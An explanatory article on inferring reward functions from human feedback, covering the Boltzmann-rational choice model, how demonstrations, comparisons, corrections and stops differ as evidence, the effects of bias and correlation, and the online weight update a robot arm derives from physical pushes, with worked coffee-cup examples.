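# Learning what people want from their corrections: reward inference from noisy and correlated behaviour

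## Rewards, corrections and the problem of inferring goals

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do or say, so that nobody has to specify the goal by hand. People's corrections are one source of evidence. For example, a robot arm might carry a full coffee cup to a table, holding it so high that it would smash if it slipped, and a person nearby might push the arm down. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* to study what a robot should do after the person lets go.

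Under older control methods, a robot doesn't change its plan when a person pushes its arm. With impedance control, the most common of these methods, the arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path. If someone pushes down an arm that is carrying a cup too high, the cup rises again when they let go, so they have to keep pushing until it reaches the table. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that this wastes information. People mostly push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so a push is a sign that the goal behind the plan was wrong too. The robot should revise the goal and carry the cup low for the rest of the way.

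It is harder to decide what the robot should do tomorrow. The person may want every cup kept low, or only full ones, or may just have wanted the arm out of the way of the television. Part of the push may have been accidental. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that a person pushing the cup towards the table can also change its angle by accident, and that objectives differ between people and can change between tasks and even from day to day. The 2017 study left open how and when a robot should apply a learned objective to new tasks.

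### Writing a goal as a reward function

To work with such questions, researchers need a way to write down what the person wants. They use a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or course of action a number for how good it is by the person's lights. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through in one attempt at the task, here the positions of arm and cup on the way from cabinet to table. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as the cup's height above the table or its tilt. Each feature has a weight, the number that sets how much it counts. In the form that Losey and colleagues use, the reward of a whole trajectory is

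R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) is the list of features, each summed over every moment of the trajectory, and θ is the list of weights. The dot means that one multiplies each sum by its weight and adds up the results.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. At four moments on the planned path, the cup's heights are 40, 60, 60 and 20 centimetres, a total of 180, and its tilts total 10 degrees. The push lowers the total height to 110, but the person's hand also twists the arm's wrist, which raises the total tilt to 30. If height and tilt both have a weight of −1, the planned path scores −190 and the pushed path −140, so the push improved the path. For someone who minds spilt coffee more, with a weight of −4 on tilt, the scores are −220 and −230, so the push made the path slightly worse.

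A learning system has to run this calculation backwards. Given the two paths, it assumes that the person preferred the pushed one and looks for weights that fit. That assumption can be wrong even in this example. Someone whose tilt weight is −4 might push the arm down and accidentally twist the wrist, and a learner that treated the whole push as intentional would then rule out the correct weights.

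A reward function is different from a policy, which is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to get from a reward to a policy. The agent tries actions and adjusts its policy towards higher reward. Learning a reward first can help a robot apply corrections to new situations. Losey and colleagues note that if corrections have taught a robot to value staying close to one table, it will also move closer to a second table, where nobody has physically corrected it.

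### Why people stopped writing rewards by hand

A programmer can choose θ directly, and this works for simple tasks, but it gets difficult when several things matter at once. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify how a driver trades one consideration off against another. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes engineers who spend much of their effort tweaking a reward until the best policy under it performs the task they intended.

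Leaving a feature out of a reward does as much damage as getting a trade-off wrong. An engineer who rewards the coffee robot for speed and a level cup, but forgets height, has given height a weight of zero, so the robot will carry the cup at whatever height is fastest. The mistake may go unnoticed for a long time if the test kitchen has a soft floor and plastic cups. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) write in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that designers can trust hand-written rewards in the environments they had in mind, but that these rewards may not produce the intended behaviour elsewhere. They therefore treat a hand-written reward as further evidence about what the designer wanted. A reward fixed at the factory also cannot suit two owners who disagree about how high the robot should carry a cup.

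The alternative goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, assuming that the agent is pursuing that reward. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, a difficulty that persists. (A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good.) Early IRL methods learned from demonstrations after they were complete. Later researchers had people correct a robot's path to improve its next attempt, and in 2017 Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues had a robot arm learn from pushes during the task. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Ouyang and colleagues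 in 2022 applied that approach to language models, using neural networks called reward models to predict which outputs people would prefer.

### Four kinds of human input

People can show a robot what they want in several ways, some of which reveal more than others. Jeon and colleagues compare them by treating every input as a choice and asking what else the person could have chosen.

In a demonstration, the person takes hold of the arm and guides the cup the whole way. The alternatives are all the other paths the person might have shown, so a single demonstration is evidence against many trajectories at once. Demonstrating is also demanding, because the person has to be able to do the task well with a robot arm.

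A comparison doesn't require that skill, because the person only has to see two trajectories and pick the better one. The choice shows only which of the two is better, and both may be bad.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a given, imperfect trajectory, whereas a demonstration does not depend on any earlier trajectory. This difference affects how much a learner should infer from a correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, stress that a corrected path may be only an acceptable recovery that the person prefers to what the robot was about to do. For example, someone who pushes the cup down by twenty centimetres may have wanted to move it thirty but found the arm stiff.

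An intervention is the decision to step in at a given moment, as distinct from the content of the correction that follows. Pressing a stop button is an intervention with almost no content. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a preference for a robot that freezes where it is over one that carries on as planned. Pressing the button shows that something bad lay ahead, but not what would have been good. The timing of an intervention is still informative. Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. What people did after stepping in was especially useful for inferring their goal, while the robot's behaviour beforehand was better for predicting when they would step in.

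An example from Jeon and colleagues shows how comparisons, demonstrations and corrections differ in what they reveal about a reward. A robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and the unknown reward has three weights, for staying off the rug, for keeping it clean and for reaching the goal. Someone compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the second. That eliminates every reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but it reveals nothing about the goal's weight, because both paths end at the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also eliminates rewards on which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good, since the person could have shown a path that missed the goal or grazed the rug. A correction reveals nearly as much as the demonstration, except about the goal, because the corrected path ends there however the person pushes. Similarly, in the coffee cup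 example, pushing the arm down is evidence about height but not about whether the cup should go to the table.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each kind narrows the set of possible reward functions. With five pieces of feedback in a small simulated world, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one imposes many constraints while every other kind of feedback imposes only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can eventually rank any trajectory against any other, which demonstrations of good behaviour cannot do. The analysis treats all feedback as a strict constraint on the reward, which assumes that people never choose the worse option,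 although real people sometimes do.

### Noise, bias and correlation

Behaviour can mislead a learner through noise, bias or correlation. The distinction matters a lot because only noise goes away with more data of the same kind.

Noise is random error. The person means to bring the cup to twenty centimetres above the table, but sometimes pushes it too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent and centred on the intended height, they tend to cancel when averaged. With a typical error of six centimetres per push, the average of thirty-six pushes is typically off by one centimetre. Most reward learning accounts for this kind of error with the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always.

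A bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction. Someone who sits low beside the table may see every cup as higher than it is and push it ten centimetres too far each time. Averaging a thousand such pushes gives a very precise estimate of the wrong height, and the learner cannot detect the error because it looks exactly like a consistent preference. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) list some of the biases that behavioural economists have documented, including short-sightedness and undue optimism. They add an example from robotics, in which a person who does not know the controls of a robot arm may steer it badly, causing the robot to infer the wrong goal.

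*Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person in a grid world who can walk to a reward at the top or one at the bottom. The person plans at most four steps ahead and so considers only the bottom reward. A learner that assumes ordinary noise infers from the walk to the bottom that the reward there cannot be much smaller than the one at the top. In the study's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality affected inference far more than which kind the person had. Some biases even made inference easier, provided the learner knew about them. The problem is therefore mainly the mismatch between the person and the learner's assumptions. A learner that knew the low-seated coffee drinker's error could correct for it by adding the ten centimetres back.

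Inferring the bias from behaviour is harder. In an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, Christiano imagines a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with that table, he considers the problem of extracting what the person wants wide open, because the table does not mark which actions are mistakes.

Correlation can prevent a learner from identifying a person's goal even when the person makes no errors. Suppose the kitchen has one table, 75 centimetres high, and its owner always wants the cup 20 centimetres above it. Every push then fits the rule "keep the cup 20 centimetres above the table" and the rule "keep the cup 95 centimetres above the floor" equally well. No number of further pushes in this kitchen would show which rule is right. But at a breakfast bar 105 centimetres high, a robot that had learned the floor rule would drive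 the cup into the side of the bar.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced a failure of this type with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They trained a reward on 52,326 comparisons between trajectories, and it agreed with 97.6 per cent of the held-out comparisons. But in nearly all the data the spoon approached from the front of the face, so ranking trajectories by how close the spoon was to the mouth gave the same order as ranking them by how far it was towards the back of the head. The learned reward used the second measure. A robot that optimised it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for a robot that optimised the true reward. The test did not reveal the problem because the test data, like the training data,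 included few approaches from other directions.

Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that feedback from environments that work differently can remove some of the ambiguity. The coffee robot would learn more from one push at the breakfast bar than from all ten thousand at the table.

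## How a human choice becomes evidence about a reward

A push on a robot's arm is evidence for one reward function over another only if the person would have been more likely to push that way under the first. A learner therefore needs a rule that gives the probability of each human action under each reward function it considers, and the Boltzmann-rational model supplies that rule.

### A formula for imperfect choice

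Suppose a person picks one option, c, from a set of options. Under the model, the probability of that choice when the reward weights are θ is

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of option c under θ, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best one approaches 1. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worst.

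In a choice between two options, the model's predicted probabilities depend only on β times the difference in reward. The model therefore predicts near-random choices between paths of almost equal value and reliable choices when one path is much better. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

The formula is older than reward learning. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a two-option version in 1952, and Duncan Luce's theory of individual choice extended it to larger sets in 1959. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces how it entered AI. Early IRL assumed that demonstrators were perfect. Around 2007 and 2008, several groups with different motives arrived at the same exponential rule. They included the cognitive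 scientists Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe, who were modelling how people infer one another's goals, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who called their method maximum-entropy IRL.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The Boltzmann formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as that average allows and so adds no further assumption. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For a choice between options worth 2 and 0, for example, an average shortfall of about 0.24 corresponds to β = 1. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default when we know nothing else about the person. But it gives no reason to think that real errors follow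 the formula, and someone who always errs in the same direction doesn't fit it.

### What a single choice reveals

Suppose the coffee robot offers its owner a low, slow path A and a high, fast path B. The robot starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. If the owner is cautious, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0. If the owner is in a hurry, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The owner picks A.

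With β = 1, a cautious owner would pick A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A hurried owner would pick it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(cautious | A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, and for an owner who picks B instead.

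| Assumed β | Chance that a cautious owner picks A | Chance that a hurried owner picks A | Belief in "cautious" after A | Belief in "cautious" after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.00005 |

The owner makes the same choice in every row, so how much the robot learns depends only on the assumed β. At β = 0 it learns nothing, and at β = 5 a single choice makes it almost certain what the owner wants.

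The last column shows the danger of a high β. Suppose a cautious owner presses the wrong button once. With β = 5, the robot's belief that the owner is cautious falls to about 1 in 22,000, and two correct choices afterwards raise it only to about 0.5. With β = 1, the same three choices leave it at 0.64. With an infinite β, a single mistake would permanently rule out the true reward. Larian and colleagues worked in that limit when they treated feedback as a strict constraint.

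### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

The owner in this example had two labelled options, but someone who pushes a robot's arm has no such list. Jeon and colleagues extend the model to cases like this and call the result reward-rational implicit choice. It requires a choice set, which is everything the person could have done instead, and a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a button press or a sentence is not a trajectory.

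A comparison is the simplest case. The choice set holds the two trajectories on show, and each option stands for itself.

In a demonstration each option also stands for itself, but the choice set is too large for anyone to list every term of the sum in the formula. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the set may even be infinite, so the formula can't be applied directly, and treats feedback as rankings instead. Other researchers estimate the sum from a sample of trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues break a demonstration into a series of choices between the actions available at each step. This also suits settings where chance affects the robot's movements, because a person there can't pick a whole trajectory in advance.

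When a person corrects the robot, their options are all the ways they could have moved the arm at that moment. A push fixes only one point of the new path, so the grounding function has to supply the rest. Jeon and colleagues use the path closest to the robot's original that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new point. Their measure of closeness links neighbouring moments, so the path bends smoothly. If the owner pushes the cup down by 20 centimetres halfway to the table, the path just before and after that moment drops too, and the learner scores the whole bent path.

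Some earlier work used a smaller choice set for corrections, containing only the robot's planned path and the improved one. With those two options, a push of 20 centimetres shows only that the owner preferred the lower path to the planned one. If every displacement was an option, the same push is also evidence that the owner did not want 30. The two-option version is therefore safer for an owner who wanted 30 centimetres but found the arm too stiff to push that far. In both versions the paths start from the same place, which explains why corrections narrowed down the reward less than comparisons did in the analysis by Larian and colleagues.

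People can also correct a robot without touching it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving things in the scene instead of pushing the robot. The coffee drinker might slide a laptop out from under the cup's path.

A person with an off switch can press it, which maps to the frozen robot described earlier, or do nothing, which maps to the planned trajectory. This type of feedback comes from the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

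Considering what the person could have done instead can also keep a learner from reading instructions too literally. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said "Stand still". A learner that includes that sentence in the choice set can infer that the person wanted something else. For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore map punishment to the trajectory the person expected to see.

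### What the state of a room reveals

People leave evidence of their preferences even when they are not addressing a robot. Shoes lined up by a front door suggest that somebody wanted them that way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a learning method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

In their main example, a robot has to cross a room to a purple door. Its instructions mention only the door, and a vase stands in the way. A person called Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Few of the routes she might have taken would have spared it by luck, so she probably cares about vases. The room tells the robot nothing about the carpet, because it would look the same whether or not she had walked on it. (A carpet that showed footprints would be informative. As Jeon and colleagues point out, an untrodden one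 suggests that people have avoided it.)

To turn this reasoning into a calculation, the method considers every past that could have led to the observed state s:

P(s | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The sum runs over all action sequences that end in s, and the Boltzmann-rational model gives the probability of each. The learner then looks for the weights that make s most likely. In reward-rational choice terms, Alice's options were all the states she could have left the room in.

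Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase in one room and a moving toy train in another. In an orchard where it had no instructions, it saw two apples in a basket and began to harvest more. In a further test, one of two batteries was gone and the toy train was running. The robot delivered the remaining battery when the train needed it, as Alice wanted. However, it could hardly tell whether she wanted the train to run or disliked batteries, since both explanations fitted what it saw.

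The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Leaving it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked straight through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered more possible routes, some of which would have broken the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too long a time, the intact vase becomes even stronger evidence, which does little harm. But collecting only two apples in a hundred steps makes her seem uninterested in apples, so the robot learns less about the tasks she wants done.

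These experiments relied on hand-picked features and a complete model of how each world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned neural networks that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the system reproduced a skill after observing a single state. That state came from a policy that already performed the skill optimally, so it gave much clearer evidence than a lived-in kitchen would. The approach also misses preferences that nobody had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air.

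### When the learner is wrong about the options

All these inferences depend on what else the person could have done. If the button for path B had been broken, the owner would have pressed A whichever path they preferred, so the press would not justify raising the robot's confidence from 0.5 to 0.77.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

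One of their simulations used a grid world with a goal square and patches of lava. The simulated person took "goal" to mean "end" and considered only paths that finished there, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so it inferred a badly wrong reward. Its behaviour then earned 0.666 less true reward than it would have with the right choice set.

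Many errors about the choice set are harmless. When Freedman and colleagues generated mismatched choice sets at random, the median loss was zero, often because the robot's beliefs shifted too little to change its best path. They also proved that if the person would have made the same choice from either set, wrongly adding options and wrongly leaving them out have opposite effects, so the average loss is zero when both errors are equally common. The largest losses occurred when each set contained options that the other lacked and the best option existed only in the robot's set. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for their true reward, and the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have.

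A learner can easily detect the error only when the person does something the learner had treated as impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner should then fall back on some safe behaviour.

### How reliable each kind of feedback is

The formula also needs a value for β. Many studies have set it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. But demonstrations take more skill than comparisons, so the same person may give erratic demonstrations and reliable comparisons.

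Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improves learning. They first asked for feedback on known reward functions and found the β that best explained the answers. Then they used that β to infer an unknown reward. They measured performance by normalised regret, which is 0 when the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 when the behaviour is no better than random.

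Fitting β helped even when the simulated people did not follow the Boltzmann-rational model. In one test, the demonstrators were short-sighted and focused too much on the most intense moments. Fitting β reduced the regret from 0.37 (with β = 1) to 0.11, while a learner given the exact biases reached 0.05. Fitting β did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about what would happen, because no value of β reproduced their behaviour well.

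Guessing β too high did more harm than guessing it too low. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the data whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise guessing low, although a learner with a low β needs more feedback to become confident.

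They also ran a study with seven people, who moved a marker across a grid of coloured squares. The screen displayed the reward for each colour, so the researchers knew what everyone was trying to achieve. They made demonstrating awkward on purpose by having the marker move six times a second and keep going in its last direction if the person pressed no key. Fitting β significantly improved learning from these demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The sample was small, and outside a laboratory it is hard to make someone pursue a known reward so that a robot can calibrate β.

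The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this order does not always hold. The learner learned most about the reward from demonstrations when β was high, but more from comparisons when it was low. An erratic person who can choose any path will often choose one that provides little information about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two paths that differ in the respect the learner needs to learn about.

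Reliability can vary within one kind of feedback too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate β for each comparison used to train a language model. Another language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's answer. A formula lowers β from near 1 to near 0 as that probability rises, so answers that are more likely to be biased count for less. The estimate depends on the answer as well as the question, so when a question tends to trigger a bias, an answer that avoids it still counts in full.

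In their tests, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β, even when three in four training labels favoured the biased one. Those labels came from adapted multiple-choice questions with a known best answer, and the researchers set the share of biased labels. Real annotators' biases may be harder to spot. Lowering β also only makes the learner ignore a biased answer, without recovering what the person would have preferred without the bias.

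### Combining several kinds of feedback

This scheme treats every kind of feedback as a choice, so in principle the learner can combine different kinds simply by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices under each reward. Each kind of feedback has its own choice set and β.

The two paths from earlier show why the separate β matters. Suppose paths A and B are again the only options. The owner picks A in a comparison, where β is 1, and then demonstrates B with a clumsy joystick, where β is 0.1. The comparison raises the robot's belief that the owner is cautious to 0.77, and the demonstration lowers it slightly, to 0.74. A robot that assumed β = 1 for both would end at 0.35 and conclude that the owner was probably in a hurry.

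The multiplication assumes that, given the reward, each choice is independent of the others. This assumption fails if one cause distorts several choices. For example, if a person misjudges the cup's height in both a comparison and a push, the robot would treat one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice of one kind of feedback over another is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead, so switching it off suggests that a nudge would not have been enough. They call the choice of feedback a meta-choice and give it its own β.

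Work in 2025 and 2026 has combined different kinds of simulated feedback on a larger scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of typical situations, and then averaged the models' predictions. In one simulated running task, the average matched the best single kind. In a walking task, it did no better than the typical single kind, and sometimes worse. As noise increased, ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward, while descriptions lost less.

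Separately trained reward models can use different scales, which is a basic weakness of averaging them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. A neural network estimates the reward of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely it is given the reward, and training adjusts the network to make all the feedback likely. The formula for stops makes an intervention more likely the further the robot's actions have fallen short of the best ones. The tests did not include corrections, but the method could use them if someone supplied a formula.

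Baur and colleagues scored the resulting behaviour from 0, for random actions, to 100, for a policy trained on the true reward. In a grid world with a cliff, the joint method scored 100, compared with 54.9 for averaging separate reward models. The joint method also tolerated some wrong assumptions about people. It kept at least 90 per cent of its score when the simulated comparisons were noisier than the learner assumed, or when the learner's assumptions about ratings or stops were wrong. But it kept only 38 to 50 per cent in two of the grid worlds when the demonstrations were noisier than assumed.

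Combining kinds of feedback helped partly because it provided more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in tasks with continuous movement. In the grid worlds, using only one informative kind often worked better than dividing the same total among several.

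## From a push on the arm to new reward weights

A robot that learns from a push has to do so while its arm is still moving. In Bajcsy and colleagues' experiments, the robot took 15 seconds to carry a cup to its destination, so what it learned from a push was useful only if it could apply it in the time that remained. The Boltzmann-rational model specifies what the robot should calculate, but the exact calculation takes far too long for a moving arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore wrote down the exact problem and then simplified it until a robot could solve it in real time.

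### The person's weights as a hidden state

They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that has to act without knowing everything about its situation. The state consists of the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, which the robot can measure, and θ, the person's reward weights, which only the person knows. At each moment the robot applies torques (turning forces) at its joints, the person may add more by pushing, and the sum moves the arm. The person's torque is also the robot's only observation of θ.

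The reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ(x) − λ‖u‖²

where φ(x) lists the feature values in state x, u is the torque that the person applies, and λ is a positive constant. The second term makes human effort costly, so the best outcome is a robot that does the task properly without anyone touching it. The robot therefore shouldn't plan on the person moving the arm for it, and should use pushes only for what they reveal about θ.

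To interpret a push, the robot assumes that

P(u | x, θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u; θ))

where Q is the total reward from now until the end of the task if the person pushes with torque u and the robot then does everything right by θ. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and every possible torque as an option. In these terms, a robot with ordinary impedance control assumes that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so it can learn nothing from one.

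An exact solution would give the best response to every push, including when to move in a way that draws out more information. But Losey and colleagues cite recent solvers that could not find an exact solution within a second, even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities, plus the unknown weights.

### Three simplifications

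The first simplification separates estimation from control. The robot acts as if it will learn θ exactly at the next moment, which researchers call the QMDP approximation. It then has no reason to experiment, so it can choose the best action under its current beliefs and, separately, update those beliefs whenever someone pushes it. The drawback is that it never acts just to learn more about θ, for example by lowering the cup a little to see whether the owner objects.

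The robot also keeps a single estimate of θ, written θ̂, instead of a probability for every possible value. θ̂ is the most probable set of weights given the pushes so far and the robot's starting assumptions. It doesn't record how uncertain the estimate is, so the robot acts on it the same way after one hesitant nudge as after ten firm, consistent pushes.

Finally, the robot works with whole trajectories. Calculating Q for a given θ means working out the best behaviour from every state the arm might reach, and the robot would have to repeat this for every θ it considers. Instead it plans the single path from start to goal with the highest reward under θ̂ and follows it with impedance control, so the arm still gives way when someone pushes. When that happens, the robot infers which path the person was trying to bring about instead of evaluating the particular torque.

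### From a force to an intended path

The robot treats a push as a smooth bend in its planned path, as in the choice model of Jeon and colleagues. The method for calculating the bend comes from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They wanted to let people change a robot's future path with a brief push, without guiding the arm all the way. Their robot bent the next stretch of its path in the direction of the force and then rejoined the original plan. People using this method on a force-feedback device exerted less force and performed better than with impedance control alone.

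Bajcsy and colleagues use the bent path as evidence about the reward. They calculate the intended trajectory as

ξ_intended = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

where U contains the person's push at the current moment and zeros at all other moments. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, and multiplying by its inverse spreads the push along the path while the two ends stay fixed. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path.

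Suppose the plan has seven points and a push lowers the fourth by 15 centimetres. If A penalises changes in velocity, the seven points drop by 0, 5, 10, 15, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres. If A did not link the points at all, only the fourth would drop, and the robot would infer that the person wanted the cup to dip for an instant. Penalising changes in acceleration instead gives a rounder curve. The 2017 experiments used acceleration and the 2021 account uses velocity, so the choice is partly a matter of taste.

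The intended trajectory is a guess, and the person never sees it. Someone who pushes the cup down halfway through the trip may want it to stay low, but the formula gradually returns the path to the planned height. The guess can still be useful because the robot does not follow this path and only needs it to differ from the plan in the right direction. The method cannot represent a preference about timing, such as "slow down near the cat", and Losey and colleagues note that this would need another way of inferring the intended path.

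### Deriving the update

With an intended path in hand, the robot can use the Boltzmann-rational model on trajectories:

P(ξ_intended | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_intended) − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

As before, Φ adds up each feature over the trajectory. The squared distance stands in for the person's effort, since bending the path further takes more force.

To turn this into a probability, the robot has to divide by the same expression added up over all possible trajectories, which is too slow. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total by looking only at the neighbourhood of the planned path, where they expect the largest terms. The probability then becomes roughly

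exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)] − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

The approximation works well for weights close to the robot's current estimate, because the planned path is nearly the best one under those weights. It gets worse for weights further away.

The robot also needs a starting assumption about θ. It uses a bell curve centred on its initial weights θ₀, with variance α. Taking logarithms and dropping everything that does not depend on θ leaves the quantity that the best estimate has to maximise:

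θ · Σ[Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

The sum runs over all pushes so far. The first term favours weights that put the intended paths as far as possible above the planned ones, and the second holds the estimate near its starting point. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Σ[Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)] − (θ − θ₀)/α = 0

and solving for θ gives θ₀ plus α times the sum. Each new push adds one term to the sum, so the robot doesn't need to store the earlier ones. It can simply apply

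θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)]

Losey and colleagues call this the all-at-once update because one push can change every weight. A feature's weight goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less.

In the derivation, α is the variance of the robot's starting assumption, so a large α means that the robot is less certain of its initial weights. In practice α is a learning rate that an engineer has to choose. The size of each weight update also depends on μ, since a path that bends further produces larger differences in the features.

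The formula doesn't make later steps smaller, so the tenth push moves the weights as far as the first if it changes the features by the same amount. The weights settle only because the person stops pushing once the robot does what they want. The robot also applies the update at every time step during a push, so it counts a long push as many observations. The derivation assumes these observations are independent given θ, an assumption that later work has relaxed.

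### A worked example

Suppose the coffee robot's reward has three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: the length of the path, the cup's closeness to the table and the cup's tilt. The weight on length is fixed, and the other two weights start at (0, 0). The robot therefore optimizes only for a short path and carries the cup in a straight line, high above the table.

The owner pushes the arm down. The intended path is closer to the table than the planned one by 0.6, but the push also twists the wrist and raises the tilt by 0.2. With α = 0.5, the new weights are

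(0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.2) = (0.3, 0.1)

The robot now plans again. The table uses invented numbers to compare three paths it might consider. A low path adds a detour, which carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Path | Closeness to table | Tilt | Cost of detour | Score with weights (0, 0) | Score with weights (0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and high, cup level | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Low, cup level | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
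| Low, cup tilted | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

Before the push, the straight path ranked highest. Afterwards, both low paths rank above it, so the robot has learned what the owner wanted to teach it. But the tilted path ranks highest, because the robot has also learned that tilting the cup is slightly good. The owner now has to push again to level the cup. If that second push reduces the tilt by 0.2 and leaves the height unchanged, the weights become (0.3, 0), and tilt no longer affects the robot's choice of path. The second correction only undoes a side effect of the first. A later version of the method changes only one weight per correction to limit such side effects.

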